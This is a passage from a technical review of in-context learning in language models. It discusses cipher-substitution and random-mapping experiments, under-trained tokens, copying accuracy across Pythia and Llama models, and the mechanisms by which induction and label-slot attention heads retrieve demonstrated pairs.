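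Their headline figure is an advantage of 7.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, averaged over prompts with 5 to 50 demonstrations. The same averages for the other datasets, and for two more of their six models, show how typical this figure is.

| Dataset | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 60% | 7.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
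| SST-2 | 50% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The largest entry is 7.1, but every average is positive. The 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate overall than the 8-billion-parameter one, but it did not gain more from reversibility. In contrast, Pan and colleagues saw a steep effect of size with abstract labels.

The design gave the models a good deal of help. It left labels, template and punctuation intact, and swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency. The researchers also picked the demonstrations so that, as far as possible, each contained at least one of the replaced tokens in the query. The review was new, but many of its substitutes had already appeared in context. (With randomly chosen demonstrations the trends were similar, though less stable.)

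It is less clear what the models learned from this. If "love" is always replaced with "today", then "today" will often appear in positive reviews, and a model can use that pattern without learning that "today" stands for "love". Fang and colleagues acknowledge that picking up the sentiment of a substitute is enough. A bag-of-words regression does the same. This explanation would fit the larger gains on the sentiment datasets, where a single word can reveal the answer, although the datasets also differ in how much text was replaced.

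On HellaSwag, the fixed cipher could also beat the noisy condition without any learning from demonstrations. In one example, "piano" becomes "titled" in both the description and the answer options, so a model can still match the option to the description. If the noisy condition scrambles the query as well as the demonstrations, it destroys that match. The fixed cipher's advantage would then be there from the start, and more demonstrations would not be expected to increase it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage was 2.5 points with five demonstrations and 0.8 with fifty, whereas on Amazon reviews, as described earlier, it grew, so the Amazon result is the better evidence of learning.

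They also examined the model with the logit lens, a technique that converts a transformer's intermediate activations into a ranking of possible next tokens. They chose 30 words, gave each a substitute, and checked the ranking just before each of 15 occurrences. Under the fixed cipher, the deeper layers gradually came to rank the substitute above the original word. The noisy cipher showed no such trend. They call the evidence promising but weak. Repetition could also explain the result, since a token that has already occurred many times in a prompt tends to become more likely, and only the fixed cipher repeats its substitutes in this way.

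#### Does it overturn the prompt-altered result?

The two results probably don't conflict, because the experiments differ in the model, the choice of demonstrations, the baseline (chance in one case, a noisy cipher in the other) and, above all, how much text they replace. On Amazon reviews, Fang and colleagues found the largest advantage with 40–60% of the vocabulary replaced. Above about 70%, the task became nearly unsolvable with either cipher. Li and colleagues replaced everything.

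An appendix to the 2023 "foo" and "bar" study provides similar evidence. Wei and colleagues remapped a growing share of the input words in each prompt. Small models generally fell to chance accuracy by the time 25–50% of the words had changed, while large ones declined steadily and usually reached chance at 75–100%. With all words remapped, even PaLM-540B and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 failed on every dataset except TREC, a question-classification dataset, and the researchers couldn't explain the exception. The labels were meaningless as well, so this task was harder than either of the others. The gradual decline suggests that the models rely on the unchanged words and perhaps infer a few substitutions from them, which they can't do when every word is remapped.

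So the prompt-altered result stands for complete replacement. It doesn't support the broader claim that models learn nothing from altered inputs.

Newer models also have trouble with complete replacement. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) enciphered ten whole languages letter by letter, gave them invented names (French became "Gerestal"), and asked GPT-5.1 to translate. The model couldn't undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions, and with no other material its translations were unrelated to the text.

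They then added word meanings, three translated examples similar to the input, and notes on grammar. This improved translation into English but hardly helped translation out of it. Even with all the material, 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those out of it got the worst possible score on an automatic error count. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these figures may be out of date.

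Names of people and places would normally be recognisable in a foreign language, so Bafna and colleagues supplied a glossary of the enciphered names. The model copied those into its translations without difficulty, so it could use a pair it had seen in the prompt, even in a language it could otherwise barely handle.

### Languages drawn at random

All these tasks are built on familiar ones, but testing whether a model can infer an entirely unfamiliar relation requires an invented rule. Wei and colleagues tried a numerical one. Each input was a list of 16 random integers, and the label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, while smaller ones beat it by at most 9. No language model they tested did better than a standard statistical classifier.

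Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, used invented languages. Each comes from a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Theirs have three states and read the letters a, b and c. Some states count as "accept", and a string belongs to the language if the machine ends in one of them. In the transducer task, the prompt lists 30 letters and writes after each whether the string so far is in the language (1) or not (0), leaving the last answer blank. For the language "an even number of a's", a short prompt might be

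```
a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a
```

and the answer is 1. In the completion task, the model sees 30 strings from the language and must finish a new one.

The comparison uses n-gram predictors, which take the last few symbols of the prompt, find earlier places where the same symbols occur, and return what usually came next. In the example, the prompt ends in "0a", and every earlier "0a" is followed by 1. This is lookup with a longer key, and it can find a match even though the whole string is new, because the string's ending has usually appeared before.

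| Method | Transducer | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest baseline (constant or random answer) | 68.9% | 53.3% |
| Best language model | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Trying every three-state automaton | 96.4% | 100% |

The best language models were Qwen 2.5 7B on the transducer task and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on completion. GPT-5 scored 83.6% and 77.9%. All of them clearly learned something from the prompt, but they did worse than a method that matches the last three symbols. Larger size didn't help on the transducer task, where Llama 3 did as well with 8 billion parameters as with 70 billion.

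One automaton treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2 and accepts a string when the sum is divisible by three. In five of nine cases, the previous answer and the new letter are enough to determine the new answer. An "a" never changes the answer, and if the previous answer was 1, a "b" or "c" makes it 0. Claude 3.5 was right in 93.5% of those cases and in 43.8% of the others, which require keeping track of the sum. The 6-gram scored 97.3% and 60.7%. Claude never mentioned a sum in its written reasoning in 1,000 attempts.

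Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generalise to entirely novel language problems, but their control experiment suggests a narrower problem. When they told GPT-5 that the strings came from a three-state automaton and let it reason, its transducer score rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, as good as trying every automaton. They tested it on only 30 automata, so small differences mean little. On the completion task, its best result with such a hint was 87.5%, still no better than a 4-gram model. At least on the transducer task, GPT-5 could find the rule once it was told what kind of rule to look for. An arbitrary mapping task avoids most of this difficulty because there is no rule to discover, although the model still has to infer that the answer is further up the prompt.

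## Random tokens and prior knowledge: what removing memorisation means

Random pairing is also meant to stop a model from answering from memory. How well it does so depends on what "memorisation" means, and it can mean three things. The first is a stored pair, an association in the model's weights such as the one between "elephant" and "gajah". The second is a stored skill, also in the weights, which here is the ability to read a list of keys and values. Training text is full of such lists, including glossaries, price lists and settings files. The third is holding the prompt's own pairs while working on the prompt.

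With an arbitrary mapping, the model can't rely on pairs memorised in training and has to take them from the prompt. The list as a whole is new, though individual pairs may be familiar. With 14 inputs and LLaMA 2's 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{63}$ possible mappings, and no training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. But a random draw could pair "positive" with "and", two words the model has seen side by side many times. The model also probably learned how to use a list in training, and an arbitrary mapping doesn't remove that skill, so a high score doesn't show that the model worked it out from the prompt.

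Storing random pairs in the weights is much slower. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a transformer with only 701,000 parameters to add two seven-digit binary numbers. After fewer than 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on 12,288 sums, it was almost perfect on sums it had not seen. As a control, they kept the inputs but replaced the answers with random digits. The model then needed 1,000 epochs to reproduce 87.8% of the training answers, and it never improved on unseen inputs. Training had to store every answer in the weights, whereas LLaMA-2-70B only had to find a pair in its prompt. The amount of information also differed greatly, with about 98,000 bits in the random answers and about 210 in a 14-name mapping.

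### Why a random token is not a neutral one

Drawing every token with equal probability makes a mapping unpredictable, but the model still assigns some outputs much higher probability than others before it sees the first demonstration. This prior can affect the answer even when it is irrelevant to the task.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) showed this with shift ciphers, like the one that turns "dog" into "grj". The probability of the decoded sentence affected how well models decoded it, even though decoding is mechanical. Badly wrong answers were often well-known sayings or quotations. Other words in the prompt also interfered. GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", apparently because the instructions mentioned ciphers and decoding.

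OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, still showed the effect. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) likewise reports better results on English words than on random nonsense words. GPT-4o encoded or decoded the first, second and third letters equally well only when the text was English and the shift was three, the shift traditionally associated with Julius Caesar, so it may have memorised how some English words look under that shift.

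A token's meaning may matter too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some attention heads copy one token at a time, while others copy whole words that span several tokens, such as "windowpane". If meaningful words have this extra route, a randomly drawn token that is a word may be easier to copy than a fragment like "ane". LLaMA-2-70B scored much higher on synonyms than on random tokens, which would fit this explanation, although a synonym is also related to its input.

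Random draws also produce inputs and outputs that happen to be associated. The association between "school" and "teacher" helps the model if the two are paired, but if "teacher" is paired with "village" instead, it pulls the model towards a wrong answer for the query "school". An output is equally likely to be associated with any of the $k$ inputs, and only one of them is its partner, so harmful associations should be $k-1$ times as common as helpful ones. With 14 inputs, the ratio is 13 to 1.

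### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some tokens are in a model's vocabulary but almost nowhere in its training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) is the primary work on these under-trained tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately, from a smaller body of text, by repeatedly merging common neighbouring strings into new tokens. A string that is common in that text but rare in the model's training text becomes a token that rarely appears in training. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is in GPT-2's vocabulary, and GPT-J, which reused that vocabulary, can hardly produce it. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as "TheNitrome" from "TheNitromeFan".

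Training suppresses such tokens as outputs. Each step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right continuation. If a token is never the right continuation, its score is lowered every time, so the model ends up giving it a very low score whatever the prompt.

Land and Bartolo use a model's weights to find tokens that are probably under-trained. In many models, training shrinks the input vector of an unused token towards zero, and the output vectors of unused tokens all point in a similar direction. They then test the 2% of tokens that look most likely to be under-trained. Each test prompt repeats a token in a way that would make any normal token highly probable next, and they count the token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%. Since this is a copying test, tokens that fail it would clearly cause problems in an arbitrary mapping task.

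They confirmed 32 such tokens in LLaMA-2-70B, including "Mediabestanden" and "Portály", 462 in Llama 3 70B, whose vocabulary is four times as large, and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. Such tokens usually make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens that are under-trained in open models with the same vocabulary, and GPT-4o's new vocabulary introduced others. The problem persists, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) is an attempt to repair such tokens in finished models by splitting the text differently.

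Li and colleagues drew from LLaMA 2's whole vocabulary, which could include tokens that the model can't produce. One such token is enough to ruin a mapping with two names. If "positive" is paired with it, the model will give the other output for both queries and get an F1-macro of 33%. But with 32 such tokens in 32,000, only about one in 500 two-name mappings would contain any, and about seven in 500 mappings with 14 names.

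These 32 don't include tokens that stand for part of a character or that ordinary text never produces. LLaMA 2 has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, many of them redundant. Even if all 256 were unusable too, fewer than 2% of the two-name functions would contain a bad token, which could lower the average by less than two points. The average was about seven points short of perfect, so most of the loss must have come from tokens that the model can produce.

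### Copying random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle different kinds of random tokens. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, released with checkpoints (copies of each model saved at many points during training). They also tested four Llama 3 models for comparison. Unless stated otherwise, the random tokens were whole English words. Each score is the share of 1,000 prompts on which the right token was the most probable in the entire vocabulary, which is stricter than requiring it to be the most probable of the outputs in use.

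In the copying task, the prompt contains a run of random tokens, a target token, a gap of unrelated tokens, and then the same run again. The model should continue with the target. With a gap of ten tokens, accuracy depended strongly on the length of the run.

| Tokens in the repeated run | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 92.0% | 39.6% |
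| 2 | 21.8% | 91.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 48.5% | 97.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 51.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Niu and colleagues call every Pythia model with more than 400 million parameters near-perfect at copying. This is true of the longer runs, but the results are far from perfect in the single-token row, which is the closest to one arbitrary pair. One reason may be that a single recurring token is weak evidence that the text is repeating itself, since words in ordinary prose often recur with something different after them. The instruction-tuned Llama may also be less likely than the base model to treat random words as text to continue. These lower figures don't carry over directly to an arbitrary mapping task, because a list of demonstrations has a fixed layout and usually repeats its pairs.

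Pythia 70M, one of the smallest models, scored 4.8% even with a run of ten. Its prompt contained the same information as the larger models' prompts, so the low score reflects a missing skill.

In a variant of the task, each occurrence of the run contains a different stretch of random tokens. With ten such tokens, Pythia 12B dropped from 99.9% to 70.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to 93.7%. The token immediately before the target was the same in both occurrences, so a lookup that used only that token would not have been affected. The models therefore seem to have relied on more of the preceding text.

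The classification task is closer to a list of demonstrations. Each line contains one or more telling words, possibly among distractors, then an arrow and a random label. With one telling word per line and no distractors, this is practically an arbitrary mapping task. Pythia 12B scored 98.4% with five labels, while LLaMA-2-70B, about six times larger, scored 93.8% on the four AG News names. One likely reason is that Pythia's outputs were ordinary words, but the prompts and scoring also differed. One distractor per line lowered Pythia's accuracy to 87.4%, and ten lowered it to 31.6%, not far above the 20% expected from random guessing.

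The models had the most trouble inferring a position. In this task, each line lists some words and then repeats the one in a particular position. With four words per line, Pythia 12B got 78% right for the first position, 22% for the second, 30% for the third, and 90% for the last.

### What happens with rarer tokens

Niu and colleagues used each token's number in the vocabulary to vary how common the tokens were. The tokenizer merges common strings early and gives them low numbers, so a high number usually means a rare token. The team divided the vocabulary into blocks of 1,000 and drew the tokens for the copying task from one block at a time. The runs and gaps were each ten tokens long.

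Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, in every model large enough to do the task. For Pythia 12B, the correlation between a block's position and accuracy was −0.76. The Llama models showed the same trend over the first 100,000 tokens, with correlations from −0.63 to −0.94, and then a sharp drop where the vocabulary switches to 28,000 additional, mostly non-English tokens. (A correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep.)

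Under-trained tokens can't explain the Pythia results, because Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 of them in the 6.9-billion-parameter model (which they list as 6.7B). Frequency doesn't fully explain the results either, because whole English words gave better results than any block of tokens, including the lowest-numbered block. That block includes many single characters and fragments, so it seems to help if a token is a word.

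Pythia 12B could hardly copy anything up to training step 512 of 143,000. By step 1,000 it could copy some common tokens, and over the next few thousand steps it largely caught up on the rarer ones, though the gap never closed completely. Across the larger Pythia models, the strength of the correlation fell from about 0.95 at step 1,000 to about 0.7 at step 20,000, and then stayed there. The gap was also similar in models of different sizes, so Niu and colleagues think neither more training nor more parameters will remove it. Their conclusion is reasonable given the Pythia results, but it extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

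Performance on tasks that need stored knowledge developed differently. The ability to translate a common noun after a few examples grew gradually through much of training. Performance fluctuated more on a task in which the prompt swaps the capitals of two countries and the model has to apply the swap. Niu and colleagues also found that, on all six tasks, the single direction in the model's final activations that best predicted the answer was strongest around step 1,000. They suspect a connection with the sudden start of copying, but so far the evidence is mainly that the timing matches.

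### Neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm?

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither mere memorisation of training text nor a symbolic algorithm. Their evidence against memorisation comes from the random tokens. They define memorisation broadly, to include text with similar short word sequences as well as text the model has seen. A run of ten random words almost certainly has no counterpart of either kind, so a model that copies it correctly must be doing something more general. This rules out stored pairs but not a stored skill, and the checkpoints show the weights acquiring one during training.

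The second half replies to Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that models complete a repeated pattern of A followed by B "regardless of what A and B are". The experiments show that rare tokens are harder than common ones, so the claim, taken literally, is false of the model's final answers. But, as with LLaMA 2's uneven scores, the copying itself might still be general, and the errors might come from rare tokens' low priors or poorly learned representations.

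A follow-up by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, supports this possibility. They looked for the circuits that do the copying, which are small sets of connections that can perform the task without the rest of the model. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training data, added a control with a natural mix of frequencies, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

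The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models therefore appear to process rare and common tokens in much the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't look for differences at the level of individual token positions or features inside a component, so they may have missed some specialisation.

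They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy what followed the query earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of pairs, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct tests confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components, and the method detected the difference. So a model can keep recalling stored pairs largely separate from looking up answers in the prompt, at least when its training rewards that separation.

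### Making the tokens more comparable

Uneven priors tend to lower the average score of a model that is otherwise good at lookup, and averaging over 500 random functions, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't cancel this effect. A prior that favours one output helps on queries where that output is correct, but a good lookup would have got those right anyway. On all other queries, the prior can only lower accuracy.

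One remedy is to draw all the outputs for a mapping from tokens of similar frequency. Pythia's training data is public, so Bayat Makou and colleagues could use actual counts. For other models, a token's number in the vocabulary is a rough substitute. Another is the set of measures that Land and Bartolo derived from model weights, since these measures tracked token frequency in the training data of the open model OLMo across ten orders of magnitude. It also makes sense to use only whole words and to leave out any token that changes when converted to text and back. The result then applies to ordinary words, not the whole vocabulary.

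Even outputs of equal frequency can have different priors after a particular query, so it is worth measuring these before showing any demonstrations. Let $x$ be the query, $r$ the right output, $r'$ a rival and $d$ the demonstrations. Then

$$\log\frac{p(r \mid d, x)}{p(r' \mid d, x)} - \log\frac{p(r \mid x)}{p(r' \mid x)}$$

is the amount by which the demonstrations moved the model towards the right output. Suppose the rival starts out 1,000 times as likely. If the demonstrations improve the odds by a factor of 500, the answer is still wrong, and if they improve them by a factor of 2,000, it is right. An accuracy score would record a failure and a success, although the model clearly used the prompt both times.

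The most thorough control is to exchange outputs between inputs. Suppose one prompt pairs $x_1$ with $a$ and $x_2$ with $b$, and another pairs $x_1$ with $b$ and $x_2$ with $a$. Query $x_1$ in both, and let $\ell$ be the log-odds of $a$ over $b$. If $\beta$ is the preference for $a$ that doesn't depend on the pairing, and $\delta$ is the effect of the pairing, then as a first approximation

$$\ell_{\text{original}} = \beta + \delta, \qquad \ell_{\text{swapped}} = \beta - \delta, \qquad \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{swapped}}\right).$$

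The preference cancels out, whether it comes from frequency, meaning or an accidental link between $x_1$ and $a$. Gao and Gao's swap of "foo" and "bar" used the same idea. With 14 names, 14 prompts are enough to pair every output with every input once. If the model can't produce one of the outputs, it will get the query for that output wrong in every version, so the faulty token is easy to find.

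## How a model finds a shown pair and copies its output

Looking up a pair takes a transformer at least two steps. Attention can easily find an earlier copy of the current token, but copying from that position would only return the input, because the output is the next token. In 2021 and 2022, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how small transformers solve this problem, and their explanation is still the standard one.

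An attention head compares a search vector $s$, computed at the current position, with a key $k_j$ at every position $j$ so far. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{s \cdot k_i}},$$

and adds $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ to the activations at the current position. The value $v_j$ is the information that the head copies from position $j$. (Researchers usually call $s$ a query, but it is a different thing from the query at the end of a prompt.)

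Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "science window", "business seven" and "world green", followed by the query "business". In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds that earlier token's identity to the current token's activations. The activations at "seven" then encode that it came after "business". In a later layer, an induction head attends from the final "business" to "seven", because "seven" came after the earlier "business".

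| Position | Token | Identity added by the early head | Came after "business"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | science | none | no |
| 2 | window | science | no |
| 3 | business | window | no |
| 4 | seven | business | yes |
| 5 | world | seven | no |
| 6 | green | world | no |
| 7 | business | green | no |

If "seven" scores 5 higher than each of the other six positions, it gets $e^5/(e^5+6)$, or about 96%, of the attention. The head copies the identity of "seven" to the final position, which makes "seven" a more probable next token.

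The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so it must be in a later layer. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task, found that single-layer models failed. In two-layer models, the training error dropped just as the first-layer heads began attending to the previous token and the second-layer heads began matching. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls the two steps "pair construction" and "match and readout". Pair construction happens before the query arrives, so the model has to prepare every pair in the list. If an input has had several different outputs, as in a noisy mapping, the head described in that paper returns them in proportion to how often each occurred.

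Full-size language models have several such heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, by measuring attention on random sequences that repeat. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, when the heads that copy single tokens were switched off, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Random outputs probably depend especially on these heads, because a word fragment or a stray Cyrillic letter can't be paraphrased.

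The simple version of the mechanism works when the query is the last token, as in Li and colleagues' prompts. Many prompts put an arrow or a colon between input and output, as in "business -> seven". The token before "seven" and the last token of the prompt are then both arrows, so a head that matched only those would match every output in the list equally well. The model has to carry the input's identity across the arrow in both the shown pair and the query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found something similar in language models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. A blank has no useful identity, so early heads copy a neighbouring token's identity to the blank and to the answer's position, and later heads match the two.

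### Label tokens as memory slots

Matching a neighbouring token does not help when the inputs are whole sentences. Gao and Gao traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B handle this case. In their prompts of sentences labelled "foo" or "bar", an arrow comes before each label and after the final sentence. Most prompts have six or twelve demonstrations, split evenly between two classes such as animals and food, or English and Spanish. Another set has four demonstrations per prompt and comes in matched versions, one with two labels used twice each and one with four different labels. Other prompts have up to six classes, or replace the sentences with invented words that differ only in spelling.

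They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. To find out which activations affect the margin, they ran a model on two prompts that differed in one place, copied some activations from one run into the other, and measured how much of the difference in margin between the two runs this reproduced.

In their account, each label token acts as a slot in a memory. The slot's value is the label itself, and its key is the class of the sentence before it. Two experiments on Qwen3-4B separate the two. When they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, copying over only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, reproduced 86% of the effect on the margin. (Copying everything at the label tokens in every layer would reproduce all of it in any transformer, even an untrained one, so only the restricted copies are informative.)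 In the other experiment, the labels stayed the same and a sentence of the opposite class replaced one of the demonstrations. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and the effect ran through the keys. The contrast is clearest in the eight heads that match most sharply:

| Change to the prompt | Effect through these heads' values | Effect through their keys |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels | −2.16 nats | +0.56 nats |
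| Replace a sentence with one of the other class | +0.10 nats | −0.55 nats |

As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, which moved the margin by only 0.08 nats.

About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers each attend from a label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's activations, where it serves as a key. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare that class with the stored keys and copy the labels that match. This is induction that matches classes instead of token identities, with the writers playing the role of the previous-token head and the readers that of the induction head.

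Switching off twenty readers lowered Qwen3-4B's margin on twelve-demonstration prompts by 0.74 nats, roughly all of it, while switching off twenty random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. When Gao and Gao copied those twenty readers' outputs from a prompt with the opposite answer, this transferred about 60% of the difference between the prompts. No single reader was necessary. The largest direct contribution from any head was 0.2 nats, so an answer that wins by 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Weak output only partly explains the large number of readers. With seventeen of the twenty switched off, amplifying the other three fourfold recovered only part of the loss, so the missing heads must have carried some information that these three lacked.

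The readers' attention followed the formula for $\alpha_j$ closely. Suppose there are $N$ slots, of which $n$ match the query's class and score $L$ higher than the rest, and let $c$ stand for everything else in the prompt that competes for attention. A reader should then put

$$m = \frac{n e^L}{n e^L + (N-n) + c}$$

of its attention on the matching slots. With $L$ and $c$ fitted separately for each head on twelve-demonstration prompts, this was within 0.1 of the measured value for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also predicted prompts with one slot per class fairly well. It failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where most heads attended to the right slots less than predicted. One strong reader gave the matching slots 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine.

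### What happens when no label repeats

In these experiments, accuracy was about 20% with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. One example of each class is enough to tell "foo" from "bar", so missing information can't explain the low accuracy with one demonstration. The model also correctly retrieved a label that appeared once, as long as the other labels in the prompt appeared more than once.

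Gao and Gao explain this with a signal that indicates whether some label has repeated. Sixteen heads in the early layers attend from each label to earlier copies of it, and other heads carry the result to the final arrow. At that arrow, the signal is a direction in the model's activations, with a reading of about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't. Switching off the sixteen heads lowered the reading from +18.3 to −0.3, while switching off sixteen random heads left it at +17.5. The sixteen heads therefore account for about half of the difference between repeated and unrepeated labels, and Gao and Gao could not find the source of the rest.

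The repeat signal matters because attention weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing to copy must still attend somewhere. When that happens, these readers attend to the first token of the prompt. With four different labels, the same strong reader put 91% of its attention there, and the model did not favour any label. Adding the repeat signal by hand lowered the first token's score, relative to the matching slots, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers, while a random direction of equal size changed it by less than 0.2 nats.

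The effect on the answer was less consistent. In Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, a normal dose of the signal raised the margin on prompts without repeated labels by 1.75, 0.95 and 1.11 nats, respectively. In the 4-billion-parameter model, which was studied most closely, the increase was 0.25 nats, which could be chance. Models also differ in how often they produce a label on prompts without a repeat. Llama-3.2-3B did so on 67% of these prompts, and Qwen3-4B on 10%.

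Training may produce a repeat signal because most text that contains an arrow or a colon isn't a list of demonstrations, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao tested this idea by training transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. When looking up the answer always worked, the signal appeared in none of six runs. When the right answer was unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, the signal appeared in all four runs that learned the task.

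Li and colleagues' prompts would not have triggered this default, because with 32 demonstrations and at most 14 class names, some pair must repeat. A test that showed each random pair only once might trigger it, and would then measure whether the model treats the text as a list as well as whether it can use one. Showing each item only once can't be a general barrier, however, because GPT 5.4 rarely failed on the short lists in Urrutia and colleagues' letter-matching task. No item repeated in those lists, although the prompt did state the rule.

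Another two dozen heads, the "brakes", lower the probability of whichever label came last. This compensates for the readers, which favour recent slots by 0.5 to 0.85 nats. Switching off the brakes in Qwen3-4B nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats compared with 0.22 for random heads, but it also left the model biased towards the latest label.

### From sentences to single tokens

Models use more heads for word labels than for arbitrary ones. When the labels were "animal" and "food" instead of "foo" and "bar", 110 more heads in Qwen3-4B mattered, many of them readers. On prompts with arbitrary labels, these extra readers attended to the same slots but hardly affected the answer. This may help explain why LLaMA-2-70B did much better when class names were paired with synonyms than with random tokens, since more heads can bring a meaningful word to the output.

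Gao and Gao also swapped the word labels, the control described earlier, to separate the effect of the prompt from the model's existing preferences. In Qwen3-4B, the demonstrations contributed 2.87 nats and the meanings of the words 2.52, so the demonstrations' margin with swapped labels was only 0.35 nats. Between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, both contributions grew, but the demonstrations' contribution grew faster, and the margin rose from −0.03 to +1.05 nats. The smallest model already had all the parts of the circuit, so the ability to follow swapped labels seems to come from a change in the relative strength of those parts.

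The final list for Qwen3-4B has 189 of the model's 1,152 attention heads. When every other head was neutralised at the final position, the model did at least as well as before on arbitrary labels. It did much worse when a random set of 189 heads was kept instead. An earlier list of 79 heads kept only about 60% of the margin. Because the test leaves earlier positions in the prompt untouched, it shows that the listed heads can read the slots but doesn't show that they are enough to build them.

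Applying these results to an arbitrary mapping task is an inference, because the inputs in these experiments are mostly sentences that the model has to sort into classes, and Gao and Gao explicitly leave binding among many classes outside their account. Single tokens should be easier in one respect. A model certainly represents the identity of a token, whereas some features, such as the third letter of a word, never became usable keys, apparently because the models didn't represent them in a readable form. But one direction in the activations is enough to tell two classes apart, while 14 class names need many more, and it is not clear that the same heads could keep 14 keys as distinct as two.

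### Heads that find the labels and heads that choose one

Yang and colleagues approached the same question from the distinction between task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, define recognition a little more narrowly than Pan and colleagues did, as working out which labels are possible. Each token has an output vector, and the model gives a token more probability the better its final activations line up with that vector. Let $a$ be what a head adds at the last position, $w_y$ the output vector of label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space that the labels' output vectors span. The recognition score of a head is $\lVert Pa \rVert$, the size of its output within that space. Its learning score is

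$$\frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert},$$

which is high if the head favours the correct label over its rivals. A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally would have a high recognition score and a learning score of zero.

They ranked the heads of six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt, then switched off the top 3% of each kind. Without the recognition heads, Llama 3 8B gave one of the labels in the prompt only about 20% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Without the learning heads, it still usually gave one of the labels, but accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, to near chance.

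They then scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so the model could not learn how text and label were linked. As expected, switching off the learning heads now made almost no difference. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", switching off the learning heads did as much damage as before, but switching off the recognition heads did little. This is slightly odd if recognition heads copy whatever labels the prompt contains, since they should then matter just as much for "0" and "1". The recognition heads may partly carry the model's knowledge of words like "positive" and "negative" from training.

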